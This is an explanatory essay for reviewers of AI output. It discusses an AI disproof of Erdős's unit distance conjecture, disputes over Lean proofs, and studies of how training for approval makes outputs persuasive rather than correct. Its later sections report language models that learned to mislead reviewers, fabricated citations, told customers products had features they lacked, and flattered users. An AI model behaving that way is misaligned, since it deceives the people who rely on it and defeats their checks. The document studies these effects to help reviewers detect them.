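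A reviewer who hears that "everyone believes" a claim should ask what reasons they have and how likely they would be to have those reasons if the claim were false. If a hundred mathematicians all believe it because nobody has beaten the grid, she should count that as one reason. She should also ask whether anyone has seriously tried to find a counterexample.

### What the belief cost

Bloom thinks most of the effort on the problem went into proving the bound. Gowers had thought about the problem a little, and he says in the *Remarks* that it never occurred to him to try to disprove the bound. He imagines giving experts a series of hints until they can find the proof, and measuring the proof's difficulty by the length of the hints. "Look for a counterexample" needs only one bit, since the alternative is "look for a proof", but he argues that it should count for more here because it was so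 unexpected. By the standard measure of surprise, −log₂ *p*, the hint carries about 3.3 bits for someone who thinks the conjecture has a 10% chance of being false.

Jacob Tsimerman tried to find a counterexample. He considered a varying family of number fields, but kept their degree, a measure of their size, below a fixed limit. He also thought of letting the degree increase, which turned out to be the right idea, but he calls this "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. It requires many choices, including how large the primes should be and how many of them should split, and it is hard to keep any intuition to guide those choices. His intuition was about where to spend his time, and he could have been right that the route was a poor bet for one person.

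The AI system instead spent most of its effort trying to build a counterexample, according to Arul Shankar, who read its recorded reasoning. It went through many ideas quickly, then worked methodically once it found the crucial one.

Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same group of experts could have found the counterexample a month earlier if they had spent as long looking for one together as they spent studying the AI's. But nobody had a reason to bring them together, and she doubts they would have agreed to work on the problem. Daniel Litt suggests that people had settled on the wrong belief, or didn't know the area of mathematics that the solution needed. He thinks specialisation may have kept mathematicians from doing some good work.

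All nine wrote after they knew the answer, and hindsight makes the missed route look more obvious than it was. Tsimerman warns against calling a proof obvious once it is complete. Wood's claim can also no longer be tested, because experts now know that a counterexample exists.

### How wrong were they?

The conjecture is false, but someone who thinks of a grid when asked for many equal distances has little reason to stop. If Sawin's bound applied to a million points, it would guarantee about 1.2 million pairs of points the same distance apart, while an ordinary grid has about 2 million.

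The bound eventually exceeds that of Erdős's improved grid, but only for extremely large *n*. His constant *C* is about 0.69 for the best choice of primes, so *n*^1.014 becomes larger when log log *n* exceeds about 50, where *n* has more than 10²¹ digits. With Tseng's exponent, *n* still needs more than a billion digits. The new arrangements may contain more pairs than anyone has proved, but these bounds give no reason to prefer them for any number of points that could exist on paper or in a computer.

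How much the error matters depends on what the reviewer is checking. An engineer's program that assumes a grid is good enough for 10,000 points needs no correction. But if a proof uses the old conjecture to control what happens as *n* tends to infinity, that step is wrong, however small δ is.

### Other beliefs that failed in 2026

AI systems helped overturn several other mathematical claims in 2026. To judge how well experts predicted these results, we need to know what they believed beforehand. Their later recollections are less reliable evidence, since people tend to remember having had doubts.

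| Claim | Belief on record beforehand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *n* points have at most *n*^(1+o(1)) pairs at distance 1 | Erdős repeatedly said it was true | False |
| Connes's rigidity conjecture | Alain Connes proposed it in 1982 | False |
| The Jacobian conjecture | – | False in three or more dimensions, open in two |
| Every group is sofic | – | False |
| Multicolour Ramsey numbers grow no faster than exponentially | – | False |

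(A dash means that the evidence of earlier belief is only a later recollection, or is missing.)

The Jacobian conjecture says that if a function made of polynomials stretches volume by the same non-zero factor everywhere, it is reversible. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes a three-dimensional counterexample that the mathematician Levent Alpöge found with a large language model. The function's factor is −2 everywhere, but it sends several inputs to the same output, so it is not reversible.

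A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a ball. A group is sofic if permutations of a finite set can approximate every finite part of its multiplication table as closely as you like (Rényi Institute, 2026). OpenAI's model constructed a group that isn't sofic, using earlier results by Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom.

If every pair of points is joined by a line in one of *k* colours, the multicolour Ramsey number for *k* colours is the smallest number of points that guarantees a triangle of a single colour.

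Gowers distinguishes between an example and a counterexample. People tend to call something a counterexample if it disproves a statement they had good reason to believe. When attempts to prove a statement keep failing, mathematicians may start to feel that there is no particular reason for it to be true, and then be less surprised by a case that disproves it. Gowers doubts that many experts strongly believed that every group is sofic. He thinks quite a lot of people expected exponential growth for the Ramsey numbers, but he once worked on the problem himself and was trying to show the opposite. So "overturned" may be too strong a word for some of these results. But he was writing a few days after OpenAI announced them.

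Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*, also says after the fact that mathematicians had come to regard Connes's conjecture as too broad. *W⁎-superrigidity for property (T) groups with infinite center*, published in June 2026, still proved cases of a related version. That shows what some researchers were working on, but people can prove special cases of a conjecture without believing all of it.

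### Why the table gives no error rate

All five claims in the table turned out to be false, but that doesn't mean experts' beliefs are usually wrong. The table contains famous results, and results are more likely to become famous if they contradict what people expected.

AI systems may also find some kinds of answer more easily than others. Gowers observed in August 2026 that almost all of the most famous problems they had solved by then had ended with a counterexample. He thinks this is because they know a great deal of mathematics and work fast enough to try many approaches that a person would consider unlikely to succeed, not because they have a special talent for counterexamples. Human mathematicians need what he calls a "nose" for which approaches to abandon. A shared belief similarly leads people to skip some searches. If so, AI systems should be especially good at finding where that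 belief was wrong.

Suppose experts believe 1,000 open conjectures, of which 950 are true. An AI system then proves 20 of the true ones and finds counterexamples to 20 of the 50 false ones. The experts were wrong about half of the 40 settled conjectures, even though they were right about 95% of all 1,000.

To estimate an error rate, researchers would have to choose a list of open problems in advance, record what experts believed about each one, and follow them all. Even then, the problems solved first might not represent the rest. Litt notes that AI systems have produced their best independent work by going through whole lists of problems and solving some, so such a study is at least possible. Until someone does one, a reviewer who sees an AI disprove a popular conjecture can't tell from this table how surprised to be.

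### Whether the claim is true and whether the proof is valid

A reviewer who receives a disproof has to judge both the claim and the argument. Experts' shared belief that the claim is true is evidence about the claim. It counts against the argument only indirectly, because a true claim can't have a valid disproof.

Suppose a mathematician knows that experts believe a conjecture, and so thinks there is only a 10% chance that it is false. Suppose also that the AI system would have offered her a disproof whether or not the conjecture was true. Before she reads the disproof, the odds that it is valid are at best 1 to 9. If her check passes 95% of valid disproofs and 1% of invalid ones, a pass raises those odds to at best 95 to 9, a probability of about 91%. The experts' belief was a good reason to check carefully, but a disproof that passes the check is stronger evidence than their belief.

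If invalid disproofs are so well written that half of them pass her check, a pass raises the odds only to 1.9 to 9, or about 17%. Wood warns in the *Remarks* that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one, and that mathematicians aren't prepared for this. She adds that the unit distance result doesn't show how often AI systems have claimed a proof and been wrong. Scientific American described most of the submissions to First Proof, a February 2026 challenge with ten research problems, as "very convincing nonsense". OpenAI's chief scientist said that six of the company's ten answers had a high chance of being correct, but mathematicians soon pointed out possible holes in at least one of the six. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that answers to such problems are hard to verify without expert review. Models have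 improved a great deal since then, so these results are weak evidence of a current model's error rate.

Some disproofs are so easy to check that neither belief nor style should matter. Alpöge's counterexample fits in a social media post. A reviewer can calculate the volume factor, put in two of the inputs and see that they give the same output. The unit distance proof took more work to check, but it was short enough for specialists to read in full. Litt, who knew the relevant number theory, quickly convinced himself that it was correct. Victor Wang thought a longer argument would have been harder to check, because people might not have been willing to spend the time.

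### Whether the formal statement says what people meant

A reviewer can leave much of this checking to a proof assistant, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. Mathematicians often use one called Lean. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal theorem follows from the stated assumptions, regardless of anyone's intuition about it. But a person still has to judge whether the theorem and its definitions mean what people think they mean, because Lean can't check that.

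The unit distance result shows how easily two formal statements can be mistaken for each other. Reservoir, an index of Lean software, lists a checked proof whose name includes the words "erdos_unit_distance" and "false". It proves that for any constant *C*, some large sets of *n* points have more than *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs at distance 1. This refutes a version of the conjecture with a fixed *C*. It doesn't refute the belief that the exponent tends to 1, because the exponent could still approach 1 more slowly, for instance as 1 + 1/log log log *n*. A separate formal problem, named "erdos_unit_distance_conjecture_false", requires a proof of the stronger bound *n*^(1+δ). The entry for the weaker theorem explains the difference clearly, but a reviewer who read only the names would miss it.

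Official statements written in ordinary mathematical language can have the same problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for finding out whether they can "blow up" by making a fluid infinitely fast at some point. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that they can. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that the proof relies on an external force designed to cause the blow-up. The official statement, which Charles Fefferman wrote in 2000, allows such a force, but most experts had been thinking of a fluid without one. Three mathematicians then proved that OpenAI's method can't work without the force, so the question most experts cared about remained open, and those who believed that a fluid never blows up without such a force had no reason to change their minds.

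A formal proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and finds that the code often puts stronger conditions on the derivatives of functions than the paper does, for example in an estimate in Lemma 8.6. The final Lean theorem can still be correct, since a formal proof may reach it by a different route, but Lean hasn't checked the paper's argument, which people would have to read to understand why the theorem is true. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed the proof was correct but found the 166-page manuscript very hard to learn from.

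### The dispute over Connes's rigidity conjecture

The question of what a formal proof had shown also led to a dispute over one of OpenAI's August results. Every group has an associated group von Neumann algebra, and very different groups can have the same one. Connes's conjecture is that the algebra completely determines any group with two technical properties, called ICC and property (T). The evidence for this was thin. According to Zhou, it took mathematicians about forty years after Connes proposed the conjecture to construct the first groups with property (T) that are determined by their algebras.

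Two small groups show how an algebra can lose information about the group it comes from. One consists of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3, with addition that starts again at 4. The other consists of the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11, added digit by digit without carrying. The groups differ because 1 + 1 is 2 in the first, while anything added to itself in the second gives 00. But their algebras are the same, because each amounts to a list of four independent numbers, which doesn't show whether digits carry. These small groups have neither of Connes's properties, so they don't contradict him. OpenAI's model used a similar difference in carrying to build much larger groups that have both properties.

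OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the model also formalised each of its arguments in Lean. In September, the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) posted part of the abstract of a paper in which Nielsen called the disproof invalid. Nielsen had traced the construction through 37,000 lines of OpenAI's Lean code and reported two independent reasons why it failed. He had also formalised both in Lean, without errors or gaps, and concluded that "the conjecture remains open".

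So both sides had code that they said Lean accepted. If neither side had added an assumption and Lean's rules are consistent, their formal theorems can't contradict each other, so at least one side must have misunderstood what its own theorem or the other side's means. Rerunning the code wouldn't show which side. A reviewer would have to check how both sets of code define the groups, the algebras and the two properties against the standard definitions.

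Other counterexamples also showed that the conjecture was false. Zhou had assembled a preliminary proof by 27 July, with help from another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and published it in August. OpenAI builds each group from two components and changes one of them, while Zhou keeps both components the same and changes how one acts on the other. *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, a paper on Anthropic's website, gives a third construction that uses different groups. MathWorld's encyclopedia entry *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture* lists the conjecture as disproved and credits OpenAI's construction.

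Nielsen was therefore wrong that the conjecture remains open, and a real fault in OpenAI's code would not have changed that. Zhou's account is also evidence against the alleged fault, because he compares OpenAI's construction with his own in detail and describes its groups as having both required properties. But he doesn't discuss the Lean code, so his paper can't show whether every definition in those 37,000 lines matches what OpenAI intended.

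## Allowing for outputs that were selected to seem right

Wood expects that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that a proof is correct than to produce a correct one. The same could be true of programs, diagnoses and shopping advice. An output can feel right because it is easy to follow, because it lacks the faults that usually accompany human mistakes, or because somebody chose it (or trained the system behind it) to win approval.

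### Easy reading and misplaced "aha" moments

People tend to take the ease of reading or understanding something, which psychologists call processing fluency, as a sign that it is true. Much of the evidence comes from the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as truer if they have come across it before. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people trivia statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another. The more often people had seen a statement, the truer they thought it was. Hassan and Barber's explanation is that fluency and truth often go together in everyday life, so people learn to treat fluency as a sign of truth. *Illusory implications* describes a rival explanation, that people believe any idea they entertain until they make the effort to reject it.

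These experiments varied repetition rather than the quality of the writing, so they are only indirect evidence about a well-written proof. Still, according to *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, the effect doesn't appear if people are already thinking about accuracy when they first see the statements. A reviewer who skims an output for the gist and plans to check it later may lose that protection.

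A sudden feeling of insight can also make an unrelated claim seem truer. Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022), in *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, showed people claims with the last word missing, such as "Free will is a powerful ____", and gave them the word as an anagram ("oinliusl"). People had up to 15 seconds to solve it, then saw the completed claim and rated it from 1 (definitely false) to 12 (definitely true). They then said whether they had an "aha" moment while working on the anagram. Ratings averaged 7.21 with an aha moment and 6.35 without one. The difference was almost the same in a second sample and when only correctly solved anagrams were counted.

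Nobody can assign aha moments at random, so the claims that came with them might have differed in some other way. A follow-up experiment is more convincing because it randomly assigned some people to rate each claim straight after its anagram and others to wait ten seconds first. The average rating was 6.94 without the wait and 5.98 with it. Another group rated each claim before working on an anagram, which came from a different claim. Their average was 5.97, so the short pause seems to have removed the whole effect.

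A reviewer who enjoys one clever step in an AI's proof might trust the rest of the proof more because of it. Pausing before she judges it may help. It may not help if a faulty argument gave her the feeling of insight, because she will probably feel it again when she rereads the argument.

When people solve a problem themselves, a feeling of insight is some evidence that their answer is right. *The Aha! Glow* summarises research on anagrams, magic tricks and picture puzzles in which solutions that came with an aha moment were more likely to be correct. But researchers can also induce false insights. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, people first saw words on a theme, then an anagram that looked like another word on that theme but wasn't. Many had an aha moment about the wrong answer, although these false insights felt weaker than true ones. An AI proof that resembles a familiar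 argument without being one might have a similar effect on a mathematician.

### Mistakes without the usual signs

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, point out that people's errors follow familiar patterns. They occur at the edges of someone's knowledge, cluster together and increase with tiredness. Someone who makes mistakes in calculus will also answer some calculus questions with "I don't know". Schneier and Sanders argue that language models' errors are spread more evenly across subjects, and that a model's wrong answers sound as confident as its right ones.

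Their essay contains no measurements and dates from January 2025, so a reviewer should treat its claims as hypotheses to test on the system she is using. They also acknowledge similarities between people and models. For example, small changes in the wording of a question can alter the answers of both.

If clumsy writing is a sign of error in human reports, polished AI writing can mislead a reviewer as well as remove a cue. Suppose half of the flawed reports by human authors contain clumsy passages, but only a fifth of the sound ones do. A reviewer can then lower the odds of error by more than a third when a human report is polished. If an AI system polishes all its reports, flawed or sound, a reviewer who keeps this habit will wrongly lower the odds by the same amount for every one.

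References are another cue of this kind, because a person who cites a source has usually at least looked for one. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions on law, medicine and other academic subjects to 12 versions of openly available models. Some were base models, trained only to continue text. The others had also been post-trained to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. When the prompt asked for citations, the estimated share of post-trained models' answers with a fabricated or misused citation rose from 34% to 74%. For base models it fell from 9% to under 1%, but they rarely cited anything, so the drop doesn't mean their citations were more reliable.

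Naboulsi also trained a scoring model on the surface features of citations, with no information about whether the sources existed. It scored the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, because they contained more citations. Naboulsi concludes that training for approval caused the fabrication "possibly, but not proven", since ordinary instruction-following could also explain the results. The models were also much smaller than the leading ones. Still, anyone who chooses between answers by how well sourced they look, without checking the sources, will tend to choose the ones with more citations, whether or not those citations are real.

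### Choosing the best-looking of 16

Suppose an AI system writes 16 solutions to a problem and a reviewer keeps the one that looks best to her. The quality of the solutions is normally distributed, scored so that the average is 0 and the variance is 1. Her impression of a solution is its true quality plus an error, which has the same distribution as quality and is independent of it.

Her impressions then have a variance of 2, and so a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 16 values from a normal curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, which gives

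$$\text{expected impression} \approx 1.77 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 2.50 \qquad\qquad \text{expected quality} \approx \frac{2.50}{2} = 1.25$$

On average, quality makes up half of the impression because quality and error vary in the same way and count equally towards it. The chosen solution impressed the person judging it partly because it is good and partly by luck.

Choosing by impression was still better than picking at random, which would have given an average quality of 0, though not as good as a perfect judge's choice, which would have averaged 1.77. But the chosen solution seems twice as far above average as it is, even though her impressions of all 16 solutions are right on average.

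Selection also makes a second gut check less useful. Across all solutions, her impression of a solution has a correlation of 0.71 with its quality. If she repeats the contest many times and looks only at the winners, the correlation is about 0.48, because the solutions that looked bad to her have been filtered out.

The halving would also hold for other curves, as long as quality and error are independent and follow the same curve. The figure of 2.50 depends on a normal curve and 16 independent attempts as well. If a few outputs seem far better than they are, and no output is actually that good, nearly all of the selected output's appeal may come from error.

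Persuasiveness may also be easier to improve than quality. Rewriting an explanation to sound more certain takes far less than finding a better proof. The attempts then differ more in how convincing they are than in how good they are, so the error has a wider spread:

| Standard deviation of the error (quality has 1) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected impression of the best-looking of 16 | 1.97 | 2.50 | 3.95 | 5.58 |
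| Its expected quality | 1.58 | 1.25 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Share of its apparent merit that is real | 80% | 50% | 20% | 10% |

As the spread of the error grows, the winner looks better but its actual quality falls. It can even drop below average if the more convincing attempts tend to be worse, for example when a false promise is more attractive than an honest "no". With an error spread of 2 and a correlation of −0.6 between error and quality, the winner's expected quality is about −0.2.

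All these figures assume that the reviewer has the same weaknesses as whoever picked the winner. Suppose someone else picks from the 16 in the original example, and the reviewer's errors are unrelated to the picker's. Her average impression of the winner is then 1.25, which is correct. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it rises to about 1.88. A reviewer is therefore especially valuable if she is fooled by different things from the people whose approval shaped the system.

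### Training that raised approval but not correctness

Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a system's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements, and the developer adjusts the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This resembles repeatedly choosing the best-looking output, except that each round also makes the next outputs more like the chosen ones.

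Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what this does to reviewers. They trained small models on two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. They tried two reward models for this task, one based on judgements of such arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. In the second task, the model wrote short programs, and its reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest tests. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The reviewers did not know whether the model had produced an output before or after the training.

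Correctness barely changed, but approval rose:

| | Story questions, task-specific reward | Story questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong outputs that reviewers caught, before training | 59% | 53% | 70% |
| Wrong outputs that reviewers caught, after training | 35% | 30% | 52% |

With the task-specific reward, reviewers misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, which is worse than chance. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, because the readers used all three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

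Training removed some familiar signs of error. Before training, the model's argument for a wrong answer might start by defending answer A and end by defending B, and readers noticed. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. Its programs contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that students looked for first, and they were harder to read. Students therefore relied on three to five simple tests of their own, all of which wrong programs could pass.

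### What later work has confirmed and limited

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the original paper's training code. The code cut the stories, which average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), to fewer than 500. Chandna et al. estimate that 86–88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story.

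They then repeated the training with the general reward, using a newer model that reasoned step by step and letting both it and the reward model see the whole story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance. Wen and colleagues had told them that the limited information was deliberate, because people often judge outputs under the same conditions.

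In the worked example, cutting the stories is like giving all 16 attempts almost the same quality, so selection can improve only persuasiveness. The 2024 study is therefore good evidence of what happens to reviewers in that situation, but not of how often ordinary training creates it. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study or the other two training setups, though they found that the code also cut off about a third of the programming problems. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but think the reported effects are probably much too large.

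Experiments with a shopping assistant show a similar effect without this fault. The assistant could see a table of product features, and the customer had to ask about them. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) compared a small model's answers before and after training for customers' immediate satisfaction. Before training, the assistant told customers that a product had the feature they wanted 87.5% of the time when it did and 11.8% of the time when it didn't. After training, the figures were 97.8% and 67.9%. The assistant had been about seven times as likely to say this when it was true as when it was false, and training reduced that to 1.4 times. When the table didn't give the answer, the assistant still said the product had the feature 84.5% of the time, up from 20.9%. The paper found that the model had not become much more confused about the facts, but its answers depended on them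 far less.

Another AI model simulated the satisfied customer in that training. *RLHS* (2025) then tested two versions of the assistant with 200 real people. One had learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the simulated customer had found out more about the purchase.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
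| People's rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Their rating once buyers knew what they had bought | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate (buyers who would return the item) | 64% | 23% |

People's first impressions of the two assistants were almost identical. Only the outcome showed which one had served them well.

A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had been one of the rewards used to train it. The new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the standard evaluations generally looked good and users in a small trial liked the update. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released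 the update anyway and began withdrawing it within days.

In that case, the testers intuitively noticed a fault that the approval figures didn't show. They knew how the company wanted the model to behave and weren't just reporting whether they liked the answers, so their errors probably differed from the users'. But this is a single success, and it became known because the update failed. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had similar feelings about updates that turned out well.

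### When checking adds confidence

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) found that checking an AI output, the natural remedy when it may seem better than it is, can leave people more confident in a wrong answer. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. In both experiments, people knew that the AI was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on 75% of the questions. The questions each had two possible answers and covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

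In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, talked to the AI, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, which was still below the AI's 75%. Half of them had read the AI's arguments for both answers before the conversation. Reading the arguments didn't improve their accuracy overall, but it did help on the questions the AI got wrong. That comparison wasn't part of the original plan, so it needs repeating.

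The second experiment gave people much more opportunity to check. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. For each question, they stated how likely each answer was, read GPT-4's answer and argument, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a list of AI-written questions to investigate.

| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
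| GPT-4's answer and online research | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer, online research and suggested questions | 73% |
| Online research only (a separate group of ten people) | 73% |
| Always agreeing with GPT-4 | 75% |

People became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened to those who stood to earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident in the final answer whenever they found support for any of the claims in GPT-4's argument. Alternatively, the questions that GPT-4 got wrong may be ones on which the easiest web pages to find are also misleading, which would make even an unbiased researcher more confident.

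The scores of the ten people who never saw GPT-4's answers varied much more. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. With so few people, this may be chance. But seeing the AI's answer may also have pulled both good and bad researchers towards the AI's accuracy. A reviewer who has time should therefore work out at least a rough answer of her own before reading the AI's.

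### Telling better outputs from more persuasive ones

Better models are more often right and much of the approval they win is deserved, so the fact that people like an output doesn't mean it is probably wrong. In the replication by Chandna and colleagues, reward and accuracy rose together once the model could find the right answers. When Wen and colleagues trained a model directly on correctness, it became more accurate and its wrong outputs fooled people far less often. The unit distance proof convinced specialists because it was correct.

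Accuracy can also rise while a reviewer's check gets weaker. Suppose she judges 1,000 outputs from an old system and 1,000 from its replacement:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 300 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs she approves | 120 | 70 |
| Correct outputs she approves | 630 of 700 | 873 of 900 |
| Share of all outputs she approves | 75% | 94% |
| Share of approved outputs that are wrong | 16% | 7% |

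The new system is better, and the outputs she approves are safer. But she now catches 30% of the errors, down from 60%, so more of that safety comes from the system. If the system is later given a kind of problem it handles badly, she will be less able to notice its errors.

To find out what has changed, she needs a way to tell which outputs are correct that doesn't rely on anyone's impression of them. This could be a full set of tests, the eventual outcome, or an expert with no time limit. She can then give both versions the same tasks, shuffle the outputs, and record her verdicts without knowing which version produced each one. If approval has risen but correctness hasn't, the new outputs are only more persuasive. If both have risen, she should also compare how many wrong outputs she approved from each version, using only tasks that both got wrong, as Wen and colleagues did. Otherwise the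 comparison may be skewed, because a better system's remaining errors may come from harder problems.

A reviewer without access to the model's old version can still ask what the developer rewarded and choose a check that the training didn't use. In Wen and colleagues' study, students checked programs with simple tests similar to the two that had decided the reward. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test its reviewer wrote but only 27% of the full set for that problem. The untrained model's program failed the first test its reviewer tried but passed 58% of the full set.

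## What first impressions detect in different kinds of AI output

A viewer may notice at once that a cup in a generated video has passed through a table, but a programmer may study one line of AI-written code for two minutes and still miss the error. A reviewer's record with one kind of output is therefore weak evidence of how she will do with another.

In many experiments, people guess whether a person or an AI made something, whereas a reviewer usually knows that an AI made it and wants to know whether it is right. Someone who can recognise AI-written prose by the words AI models tend to overuse may have no idea whether it is true. Most of the experiments gave people plenty of time, so they are only a rough guide to instant reactions.

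### Questions that people find easy

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that people find easy but at least one earlier model had got wrong. One question is how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models, which include GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Across all 18 models, nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misperceiving an image.

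To check that the questions were easy, Kelly and colleagues took 136 of them and had four people answer each one with pen and paper. People typically took about a minute per question and got 90.8% right. That score is inflated because the researchers had dropped every question that fewer than three of the four people solved. On the original 315 candidate questions, people got 80.3% right.

People did worst on mathematical and rule-following questions (76%) and best on visual ones (84%), while models did best on the mathematical ones (98%) and worst on the visual ones (83%). The models answered only the questions kept after the selection, so the order of the categories can be compared between people and models, but the percentages can't.

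These scores measure how well people answer questions, not how well they judge an AI's answers. But a reviewer could answer each question herself and flag the AI whenever they disagree. If she is right 90.8% of the time, regardless of whether the AI is right, she flags at least 90.8% of its wrong answers and 9.2% of its correct ones. Her flags have a likelihood ratio of about 10. If the AI is wrong 3% of the time, it is still right in about three-quarters of their disagreements.

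This calculation assumes that the reviewer and the AI don't tend to fail on the same questions. Kelly and colleagues' results give this assumption some support. Models correctly answered 89% of the questions that all four people had solved, and 93% of those that only three had solved. These results also give a reviewer no reason to trust an answer more because the question seemed easy to her.

A person who only glances at the picture and the answer would probably miss many counting errors. In 173 of the 303 counting errors that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model was off by one. Nobody can tell 12 keys from 13 without counting them, so an answer off by one is unlikely to feel wrong.

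Some questions mislead both people and models. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the altered version it was given. Three of the four people made a similar mistake by naming a real treaty when a question asked about an event that never happened. A reviewer who makes the same mistake as the AI will feel that its answer is right.

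Kelly and colleagues found that Anthropic's models hedged in 39% of the failures, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. They didn't record how often the models hedged when they were right, so we can't tell from these figures whether hedging is a useful cue that an answer is wrong.

### Impossible physics in generated video

*Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a reviewer's job. Sixteen untrained viewers made more than 12,000 judgements about whether short silent clips looked physically realistic. Half the clips were real. The others came from five generators, including Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 Fast, and the researchers chose them because they contained clear physical glitches.

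Zhang and colleagues measured how much more often viewers accepted real clips than generated ones (*J*, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate). The difference was 25 to 37 percentage points for scenes filmed from the outside, depending on the generator, and 48 to 62 points for scenes from the point of view of someone working in a kitchen.

A value of *J* can correspond to very different likelihood ratios, because

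$$\frac{H}{F} = 1 + \frac{J}{F}$$

Suppose viewers flag AI-generated clips at a rate 25 percentage points higher than real ones. If they flag 30% of AI-generated clips and 5% of real ones, an AI-generated clip is 6 times as likely to be flagged as a real one. If the rates are 65% and 40%, it is only about 1.6 times as likely.

Viewers may have done better on kitchen scenes because the generators' glitches were more obvious there. Zhang and colleagues suspect that generators were trained on less first-person footage and struggle with the moving camera. Earlier research summarised in *PhyProbe* (2026) found that people reliably notice conspicuous physical violations but overlook subtle ones. If so, viewers will catch a smaller share of errors as generators improve, even if the viewers stay just as perceptive.

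Viewers were better at noticing that something moved or changed shape wrongly than at noticing faults in light or heat. Experience may explain part of this. People constantly predict where objects will go, to catch or avoid them, and find out at once if they were wrong. They rarely have to predict where a reflection should fall. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that faults in light and heat are harder to see or take more expertise to judge.

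Viewers also did better than ten AI models that judged the same kind of clips. The best model's *J* was 19 points for outside views and 10 for first-person ones. These models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, are older than most of the ones Kelly and colleagues tested, so newer models may have narrowed or closed the gap.

In *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) showed 40 people five-second clips of physical scenes, half real and half generated by Veo 3.1. People watched each clip twice before deciding whether it was real, and were right 78.4% of the time.

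In one experiment, people watched video clips twice. The first time, they mostly looked where a computer model of visual attention predicted they would. The second time, they looked elsewhere more often. In one clip, a dispenser pours juice into a glass but the level of the juice doesn't change. Viewers first watched the stream, then paid more attention to the level on the second viewing. The experiment doesn't show how much the second viewing improved their accuracy, because they gave their verdict only after both. Still, replaying a five-second clip takes little time, and a reviewer could use the replay to look at something other than what first caught her eye.

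### Telling AI pictures and videos from real ones

In other experiments, people only had to judge whether an AI had made something. These results matter to anyone who receives pictures or recordings from strangers. For a reviewer of AI output, they are useful mainly because they show how quickly the cues change.

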